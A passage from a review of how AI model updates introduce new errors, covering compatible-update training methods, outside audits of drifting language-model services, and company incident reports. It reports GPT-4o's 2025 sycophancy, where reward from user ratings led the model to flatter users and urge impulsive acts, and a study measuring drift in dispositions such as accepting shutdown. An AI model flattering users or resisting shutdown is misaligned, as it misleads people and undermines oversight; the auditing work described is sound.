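| Penalty of Bansal and colleagues' form, λ = 1 | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Imitation only where the old model was right (α = 0, β = 1) | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Imitation everywhere (α = 1, β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 models, old and new | 25.98% | 1.70% |

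On iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, the simple penalty raised new errors from 7.77 to 11.07 percent, while focal distillation reduced them to 2.71 percent. Yan and colleagues think it is hard to find a λ that is large enough to have an effect but does not make the network memorise its training images. They argue that imitating only correct answers gave weak results because the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images. Too much emphasis on correct answers also fails, since setting β to 20 gave 6.94 percent new errors and raised the error rate to 33.55 percent.

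The two studies disagree about imitation, probably because their old models differed so much in quality. Yan and colleagues' old classifier was as accurate as the new one and was trained on the same data, so its outputs were worth copying. Bansal and colleagues' first model was much weaker than its successor.

The trade-off changes again when the new model is larger. For an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the simple penalty gave an error rate of 24.41 percent with 3.78 percent new errors, and focal distillation gave 26.32 percent with 2.90 percent. Per 10,000 images, focal distillation avoids 88 new errors but leaves 279 more old ones uncorrected. It is worth using only if a new error is more than about three times as harmful as an old one.

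The box-labelling game offers a way to estimate that ratio. For a user who knows the old boundary perfectly, a new error turns a 4-cent gain into a 16-cent loss, a difference of 20 cents. An old error that remains costs her at most the 4 cents she could have gained from a correction. The ratio is therefore at least five, which favours focal distillation. For a new user who accepts everything, old and new errors are equally harmful, so the more accurate model is better.

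Ensembles, which average the outputs of several models, reduce new errors because the random differences between models partly cancel out. But an ensemble of 16 models takes 16 times the computation of a single model, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large services.

All these methods do less well when an update adds new categories. When Yan and colleagues expanded a classifier from 500 to 1,000 categories, 8.05 percent of the test images from the original categories became new errors, and focal distillation reduced this only to 7.07 percent. Ricci and colleagues attribute such errors to shrinking margins, the gaps between the model's score for the right category and its highest score for any other. With more categories, these gaps narrow, and a small change can put the wrong category ahead.

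To reduce new errors, they add a constant to the scores of all new categories during training. To classify an image from an old category correctly, the model must then learn a wider gap between that category's score and those of the new categories. They remove the constant when the model goes into use. Because the constant alone would make the model worse at the new categories, they also train the model to imitate both the old model and a separate new model trained in the ordinary way. With a ResNet-18, new errors fell from 14.04 to 9.26 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and from 9.15 to 6.09 percent on ImageNet. Overall accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training.

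### Compatible updates for language models

Companies often adapt a general language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights. When a new version of the general model comes out, they have to retrain the adapter. In the Apple study *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects users of the adapted model. They updated Llama 1 to Llama 2, both with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Accuracy hardly changed, from 72.74 to 72.91 percent, but the updated model made new errors in 10.27 percent of cases.

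MUSCLE trains another adapter, which starts as a copy of the new one. For each token in the training text, this adapter learns to match the new model's probabilities if it already predicts the token correctly, and the old model's if it does not. The company does not have to keep the old model running after the update.

On HellaSwag, MUSCLE reduced new errors by 41 percent, to 6.10 percent of cases, but it also raised accuracy to 79.53 percent, and a more accurate model usually makes fewer new errors. Yan and colleagues' relative rate adjusts for this by dividing the rate of new errors by the rate expected if the two models erred independently, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. MUSCLE lowered the relative rate from 52 to 41 percent, a reduction of about a fifth, so roughly half of its apparent gain in compatibility comes from higher accuracy. Echterhoff and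 colleagues suggest that accuracy rises because the adapter combines knowledge from both models.

The method helped little when the new model was much better than the old one. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, new errors on HellaSwag rose from 3.09 percent without the method to 3.33 percent with it. Phi 1 solved only 3.4 percent of GSM8K problems, and using it as a guide reduced its successor's accuracy from 30 to 27 percent. Compatibility with such a poor model has little value, since users would have had few correct answers to rely on.

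Another approach keeps the old model and sends it the cases where the new one seems likely to make a new error. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for choosing these cases. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence identified new errors fairly well among questions the old model had answered correctly. A randomly chosen new error ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct 82 to 85 percent of the time. But a company usually does not know which old answers were correct, and among all questions the figure fell to 59 to 63 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

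In three trials, the researchers sent the riskiest 10 percent of cases to the old model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old model also got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right. The researchers had chosen the signals after seeing the results, so even the 1.8-point gain may be an overestimate.

Developers can also count new errors when they change something other than the main model. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts them query by query when developers upgrade retrievers, the programs that find documents for a language model to use. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) is about teaching a model to decline questions it cannot answer. Its method, ReFrain, sets the threshold for declining based on how many previously correct answers the model would lose.

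### Which new errors matter

The compatibility score requires a right answer for each case. Summaries of conversations have none, so Echterhoff and colleagues used ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised the average score slightly, from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49 percent of the summaries scored lower than before. Losing a single shared word counts as a decline, although a reader might notice no difference or prefer the new summary, so they also report the average size of the declines. They argue that a change from one wrong answer to another matters too, because users may have learned to deal with the old mistakes.

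Even where right answers exist, the compatibility score gives every new error the same weight. Backward Compatibility ML gives the example of a company that scans receipts and checks for fake business names such as "Nlke" or "G00gle". An update trained on badly labelled characters confuses "0" with "o", so the fraud check may fail even if the software now reads more words correctly overall. A breakdown of the new errors by character reveals this danger, but the library's compatibility score of 89 percent does not.

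Two updates with the same score can also differ in how easily users can adapt. The 50 new errors in the opening example give a score of 0.94 however they are distributed. Suppose they all fall among 100 elderly patients on whom the old model was always right. At the game's payoffs, a doctor who notices this and decides for herself on those patients earns $32 from the other 800 cases in which she used to accept the model's advice. If the errors have no recognisable pattern, the model is still right in 94 percent of the 900 cases, so she does best to go on accepting its advice in all of them, and she earns $26. Concentrated errors therefore do less harm than scattered ones if users discover the pattern, and the same harm otherwise.

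A compatibility score also depends on the test cases. D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies of a classifier disagree more on unusual images, so a score from a standard test set may be too high for users with other kinds of data. A new model that is compatible with the old one on ordinary inputs may still be worse at resisting deliberately altered ones. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that positive-congruent training was not designed to prevent this loss.

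Preserving the old error boundary helps only users who had learned it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts Bansal and colleagues' penalty to individual users to improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. The average effects of its eight versions ranged from a 6.4 percent worsening to a 10.2 percent improvement, with large differences between users. For this approach, developers must also maintain different models for different people, which may be impractical for a service with many users.

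## Audits of language models over time

A developer can find new errors by running the old and new models side by side. Outsiders can only send prompts to a service and record its answers, and once the provider withdraws a version, those records are all they have of it. An outside auditor therefore has to send a fixed set of prompts with fixed settings before the model changes, then send the same prompts with the same settings later and compare the answers.

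Some answers will differ even if the service has not changed. If a system answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, two runs will disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). To allow for this, the auditor also sends every prompt twice on the same date. The share of answers that differ is the self-disagreement baseline, and only disagreement beyond it is evidence of a change between dates. To check for such a change, the auditor can use a permutation test. She pools the answers from both dates, splits them at random into two groups thousands of times, and counts how often the groups differ at least as much as the real ones did. If this happens in fewer than 5 percent of the splits, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between dates.

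*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions. Two runs of the same version disagreed less often, on 2.8 percent of questions for March and 7.0 percent for June, so random variation explains only a small part of the change.

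### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI offered both versions of each model to developers as snapshots, which let Chen and colleagues give the old and new versions the same eight tasks, including the four below. They counted code as runnable if an online judge for programming exercises accepted the model's reply without edits.

| Task | Prompts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
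|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, correct | 500 | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Code runnable as written | 50 | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Same code without the surrounding text | 50 | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 100 | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

GPT-4 became much worse at identifying prime numbers between March and June, while GPT-3.5 improved. The prompts told the model to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it mostly answered only "Yes" or "No", averaging 4 characters. Without the instruction to reason, GPT-4's accuracy fell less, from 59.6 percent in March to 51.0 percent in June, so most of the decline seems to come from the June version not following the instruction.

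The code results have a similar explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. The number that ran as written fell from 26 of 50 in March to 5 in June. With the marks removed, 35 of the June programs passed. In a sample of 50, the increase from 26 to 35 could be chance, but the fall from 26 to 5 is too large to be.

The first version of the study, from July 2023, tested only prime numbers and did not check whether the code was correct once the extra text was removed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, and that cheaper later training, which developers repeat regularly, determines which capabilities it displays. They tested the models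 on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, all four models were equally bad at identifying primes.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers and the test of cleaned-up code, which produced the figures in the table. The new results support what the critics said about the June version, which called almost 99 percent of the numbers composite. It was right on nearly all the composite numbers and on only 2.4 percent of the primes, so its score depends almost entirely on the mix of numbers in the test.

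The March version cannot have answered "prime" every time, because it would then have scored 50 percent on the balanced set instead of 84. The two teams probably disagree because they chose different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, which leaves only about one in 20 of the composites in the range. Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites, more than four in five of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently find small factors and answered "prime" when it found none. The June change would therefore have deprived users with ordinary numbers of a useful tool, but made very little difference to anyone testing only numbers without small factors.

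The critics' distinction matters less to users than to researchers. If a user's usual prompt stops working, the system has become less reliable for her, even if another prompt would still get the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves. Users put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit their tasks, and a change in behaviour can undo that work.

A change in a model's output that a person would hardly notice can break software. When the prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 followed the instruction exactly in 99.5 percent of cases in March and 0.5 percent in June, because it had begun to capitalise the first letter. A program looking for the lower-case word would fail. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, described coming to trust a behaviour that then changes without notice,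 causing the application built on it to malfunction.

A change in a model's behaviour can also make software that uses it work better. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside a program that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2 percent in March to 37.8 percent in June. In one March failure, GPT-4 found the right answer but did not write it in the format the program required.

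GPT-4's performance changed less on a medical licensing exam, but the results give more information about new errors. Its accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, and 12.2 percent of its answers changed. New errors must exceed corrections by 4.2 points, and the two together cannot exceed 12.2 percent, so new errors affected between 4.2 and 8.2 percent of the questions. The compatibility score is therefore between 0.91 and 0.95. A user who had learned where GPT-4 was right could have met nearly twice as many new errors as the fall in accuracy suggests.

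### How small a change an audit can detect

Suppose a service was right on 80 percent of prompts and is now right on 77 percent. If the auditor sends *n* different prompts to each version, the standard error of the measured difference is

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23)/*n*] = √(0.3371/*n*).

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, she needs a standard error small enough that the true difference is 2.8 times as large. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 percent level, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance.) This gives

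*n* = 2.8² × 0.3371/0.03² ≈ 2,940 prompts per version.

A common shortcut is to assume 80 percent accuracy for both versions when calculating the standard error, which gives about 2,800 prompts. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many prompts.

Sending the same prompts to both versions reduces the number of prompts needed, because prompts that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison. If the new version introduces errors on 7.5 percent of prompts and corrects errors on 4.5 percent, the difference is still 3 points, but its standard error is √[(0.12 − 0.03²)/*n*], so about 1,040 prompts are enough. The reduction is smaller when more results change between versions. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, about 34 percent of results would change, and using the same prompts would not reduce the number needed.

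These figures assume that each prompt provides independent evidence. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), the auditor asks each question in six wordings, and the answers to the same question tend to be similar. This multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three, and a threefold increase would raise the number of prompts needed from 1,040 to about 3,100. Kaplan therefore counts each question, rather than each wording, as one piece of evidence.

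Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. His method adds checks that laboratories use for weighing scales. He measures the same model twice, which should show no difference, and then measures models he has altered by known amounts. When he finds no change, he reports how large a change he could have missed. In 40 comparisons of a model with itself on 30 questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

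To produce known changes, Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When 75 percent was harmful, Qwen gave the desired answer to the self-interest questions only 1.2 points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, a difference too small to detect. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it did so 30 points less often. An auditor who tests only the default setting could miss a change that users see when a provider or customer reduces reasoning to save money.

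A change in one disposition can also fail to show up in an overall score. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the total did not change detectably, although the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Kaplan did not test any provider's updates, so the study shows how well such an audit can work, but not how often commercial services drift.

He also found a limit to what careful sampling can achieve. The same unmodified model gave readings up to about 3 points apart when run on different servers. These differences were no longer statistically clear once he excluded replies that took no position. Still, an auditor who finds a fall from 80 to 77 percent should check whether a change of server could explain it.

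### Two apparent reversals

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to users who drift into delusion or conspiracy theories. Another language model simulated the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders scored harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

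One comparison used 14 opening prompts to test ChatGPT-5 under a single model name in OpenAI's developer interface. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, but in October it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour.

The model name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI describes as pointing to whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so some change is expected, but the size of this one is surprising. The August conversations came from an earlier project, SpiralBench, and Kirgis and colleagues did not run the August version twice to measure how much its responses varied between runs. ChatGPT-4o's scores partly make up for this. They stayed about the same in the same comparison, which counts against a general change in the test or the grading. Because there were only 14 prompts, the direction of the change is more credible than its exact size.

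The experience of ChatGPT's own users is less clear because the August test did not include the chat window, where the reversal may have been larger or smaller. In October, human graders gave ChatGPT-4o 12.7 points per turn for harmful behaviour in the developer interface and 7.4 in the chat window. ChatGPT-5 received 2.0 and 2.3.

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims that a dated model snapshot changed. In the experiment, GPT-4o judged answers that another model had written using one of 11 prompting strategies, and strategies that won became more likely to be used again. Liu measured how far training on text tasks altered the strategies that the system later settled on for visual tasks. The measure averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero, meaning no effect, in all eight runs in June. Liu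 concludes that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation.

Other explanations seem at least as likely. Liu reached the snapshot through a proxy service, api2d, which could have changed what it delivered. On 27 June Liu ran the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned, at 1.25 and 1.01 in two sets of five runs. If OpenAI had permanently altered the snapshot, the effect should have been missing there too. Liu calls the DMXAPI test a completed replication on the official interface, but also lists the lack of an official replication among the study's limitations.

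The exact zeros are suspicious. The program draws strategies at random, so even a judge with new preferences should leave small differences between runs. A fault that stopped the judge's verdicts from reaching the program would explain the zeros more easily. Liu excluded another GPT-4o result in the same paper, also exactly zero, as a data artefact. The difference between May and June is far too large to be chance, but a significance test cannot show whether a new model or a broken connection caused it, so the case is weak evidence that dated snapshots change.

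### Finding the cause

Auditors can test a proxy by comparing it with the provider's own service on the same day. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked both services to make simple choices, such as picking a number from a list, and compared how often each option came up. Five prompts and 250 requests were enough to detect most substitutions among 16 models. But a hidden instruction or altered setting can also trigger a detection, and Miao and colleagues state that their test alone cannot distinguish these from a different model.

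Other methods detect change cheaply enough for constant monitoring. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token and record the probabilities the service reports for it. In tests on open models, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. They checked 189 endpoints (model services at particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes among the 147 endpoints at six of the ten providers, or a little over one per endpoint per year.

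Only 23 percent of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to language model services, report token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect model changes from the text of the answers alone. It uses prompts for which two output tokens are nearly equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters which one appears.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs an independent test at the 5 percent level every day has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a month. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a sequential test, which accumulates evidence across checks and lets the auditor stop at any time.

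None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. A change anywhere in the service, from the weights to the hardware, can alter the same probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues do not try to determine where it arose. An alarm also does not mean that the answers have become worse, because a test that can detect a single training step will also detect changes that make no difference to anyone's work.

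### What a user can notice

A user who compares thirty conversations before an update with thirty after it has far less evidence than any of these auditors. If accuracy falls from 80 to 77 percent, she should expect about six errors before the update and seven after. Even if accuracy stayed the same, the difference in errors between the two sets would have a standard deviation of about three. She could reliably detect a fall only if accuracy dropped to about 47 percent, and only if she recognised every error and her tasks were equally hard in both periods.

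A doctor is more likely to notice the new errors if they fall in one kind of case that she knows well. In the earlier example, the new model was wrong on a quarter of elderly patients, or seven or eight in every thirty. If the old model almost never failed on them, a doctor who checks the outcomes would notice the change, but one who has stopped checking because she trusts the model might not.

Users' complaints are better evidence of a change in a model's style than of a small loss of accuracy, because changes in style are much easier to see. A user needs only a few answers to notice that a model has stopped explaining its reasoning, as GPT-4 did on the prime-number questions. Complaints can also increase when the model has not changed. Willison (2023), a software developer, thought it more likely that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off. He also objected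 that OpenAI published no release notes, which left developers building on a platform that changed in undocumented ways.

The audits cannot show whether users noticed the changes or adjusted their trust, because they record only what the models did. Kirgis and colleagues studied conversations, but the user in them was a language model.

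## Incident reports: changed behaviour in chatbots and coding assistants

Outside auditors can often detect that an AI service has changed, but they can rarely find out why. Developers can investigate the cause internally, and they sometimes publish their findings when enough users complain. OpenAI published findings on ChatGPT in May 2025. Anthropic published findings on its Claude models in September 2025 and on its coding assistant, Claude Code, in April 2026.

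### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT to the reward signals that score the model's answers during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

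An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10 percent of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, so users had no reason to treat the model's approval differently from before. Suppose that half of a user's plans are sound and that the old model approves 90 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the others. About 82 percent of the plans it approves are then sound. If the new model approves 98 percent of the sound plans and 80 percent of the others, the figure falls to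 55 percent, well below the 80 percent at which accepting advice breaks even in the box-labelling game.

OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the update, but the test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had probably pushed the model towards flattery in training. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

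OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours, and the whole incident lasted about five days.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the changed behaviour of the company's models to three faults in the software that runs them, not to new training.

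| Fault | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) |

The routing error at first sent 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs, of up to a million tokens. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests across servers, which accidentally raised the share. It reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share was lower for customers who used the same model through other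 companies, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The compiler fault could make the model overlook the most likely next token. If a model gives "Paris" a 97 percent chance as the next word, losing that word leaves only poor choices. Anthropic had seen a similar problem in December 2024. One part of its software stored probabilities with 16 bits and another with 32, so the two parts could rank different tokens as most likely. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they thought they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate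 method of finding the most likely tokens. This method returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could succeed one time and fail the next.

Users' accounts contradicted one another partly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that the server that answered one message usually answered the follow-ups too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and 0.8 percent of all messages, or 400, go to the wrong servers. If each message were routed independently, about a third of the users would have at least one message misrouted, and almost nobody would have more than three. If every conversation stayed on one server, eight users would have all 50 messages misrouted and the other 992 none. The eight would report that Claude had become much worse, and the others would reply that it was fine. Both groups would be right about their own experience,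 but someone reading their posts could not tell how far to trust Claude. Actual routing was somewhere between these extremes.

A fault of this kind barely changes an average score. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, a benchmark score of 80 percent would at first have fallen only to about 79.4 percent. By the calculation in the previous section, an auditor would need about 62,000 prompts per version to detect such a fall reliably. Anthropic says it missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the company's tests did not capture what users were describing. It adds that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported, and that it did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's change to the servers.

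Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic began investigating late in the month. The first public explanations were incomplete. Willison (2025) quotes a notice about a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4.1, which matches the corrupted output. On 9 September, in its status log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported two resolved faults and listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the second. Eight days later it wrote that it could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4. The last fix came 44 days after the first fault began.

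### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 were all to the product around the models, and the models' weights stayed the same. In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to medium because at high effort Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic had explained the change in a message inside the program and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

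The second change went wrong because of a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it at the next step. It also caches a processed copy of the earlier text, which makes each new message cheaper and faster. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, and the service then has to process the whole conversation again. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a feature that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive, and noticed that it chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached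 their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April.

The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it reads a file or runs a command) and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, 47 days after the first change.

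Anthropic's tests had shown that lower effort reduced quality, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The memory fault went undetected in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the way the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with the length limit. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each and used a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

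### The dispute over Anthropic's silence

Critics objected to both the faults and how Anthropic handled complaints about them. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of "silently" degrading the product for seven weeks while users assumed the problem was their own. It quotes a developer who accused the Claude Code team of "gaslighting" anyone who raised concerns. Kris Kang of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, said developers who are not told of a change must guess whether a problem comes from their code, their prompt, the model or the tools.

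Anthropic says it began looking into the reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. This explains why it took so long to identify the causes, but not why it said so little in the meantime. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre told LeadDev that developers value an acknowledgement during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause.

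Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in the program, so "silently" is still too strong a word for that change. Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is true of the weights, but on 4 March the company knowingly accepted slightly worse results in exchange for speed.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading files before it acted to editing them straight away, and concluded that nobody could trust it with complex engineering. Lower effort and lost reasoning could each have caused the shift. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that her findings fit Anthropic's explanation closely, although the company's report does not confirm all of them.

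InfoQ also collected individual users' complaints, which Anthropic's report neither confirms nor refutes. One user claimed that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Others objected that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected and showed this only in detailed logs. One commenter said that a programmer working with Claude can see a drop in quality and correct for it, but that in an automated process the errors may not appear until several tasks later.

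### Why the tests missed what users noticed

In each incident, users complained before the company's tests showed a problem, or after the tests had given good results. The tests missed the problems for different reasons. OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, but people can like an answer that misleads them. Anthropic's tests in 2025 averaged over many requests, most of which were fine. In 2026, its tests of the length limit were too narrow, and not all its staff used the public version of Claude Code.

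A user who repeatedly encounters a fault has better evidence of it than an average score provides. But companies constantly receive complaints, including from users whose system has not changed, and at first they cannot tell which ones matter. Complaints became useful to Anthropic when they included examples that engineers could reproduce.

Several changes close together also make it harder for users to learn what has gone wrong. A programmer who noticed that Claude's memory got worse after her lunch break could have started a new session each afternoon. But until 7 April the lower effort setting was also making answers worse in sessions without a break, which would have hidden the pattern. Anthropic introduced the length limit six days after fixing the memory fault, just as users might have begun to trust the program again. OpenAI released its changes in a single update, so users could not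 have separated their effects.

### Investigations with less clear results

Companies usually publish a report only when they have found a cause. Willison said in August 2025 that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. Such complaints normally don't lead to a report, so someone who read only about the three incidents above might conclude that complaining users are always right.

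Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had complained of worse performance since about the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, although neither staff's own use nor the main product statistics showed any sign of it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's investigation found no single large fault but did find some smaller ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a programming error made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

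Part of the decline may have come from changes in how people used Codex rather than from changes in the model. When a conversation becomes too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and accuracy falls each time. A growing share of sessions needed these summaries. People were also connecting more external tools to Codex, while the Codex team recommends simpler set-ups for the best performance.

The Codex team may also have missed a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer named Fitch, describes one that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025, a month before the team's report. Programs that Codex started could receive different settings from those on the user's own computer, with no error message. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026. The account is his own, and the fault came too late to explain complaints made in September, but it suggests that the team's failure to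 find a large fault is weaker evidence than it seems that none existed.

Companies also choose which causes to make public. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail. Harmless faults are easier to publish, such as the one OpenAI describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often. OpenAI found this after users complained that the model was overly familiar and a safety researcher asked colleagues to check for the word.

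The cause was a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward favoured metaphors about such creatures. Answers using this personality made up 2.5 percent of all answers but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times as high as in other answers. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, partly, OpenAI thinks, because it trained later models on text that earlier ones had written. As with the thumbs-up reward, a signal meant to improve one behaviour changed another. Users can notice goblins more easily than excessive agreement, which is easy to mistake for good advice.

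### Hidden limits and suspicion of sabotage

None of these reports measures trust. The Codex team came closest, since it looked for links between faulty hardware and user retention. Retention measures reliance, and people stop using a product for many reasons. Cancelled subscriptions, which LeadDev mentions, have the same weakness.

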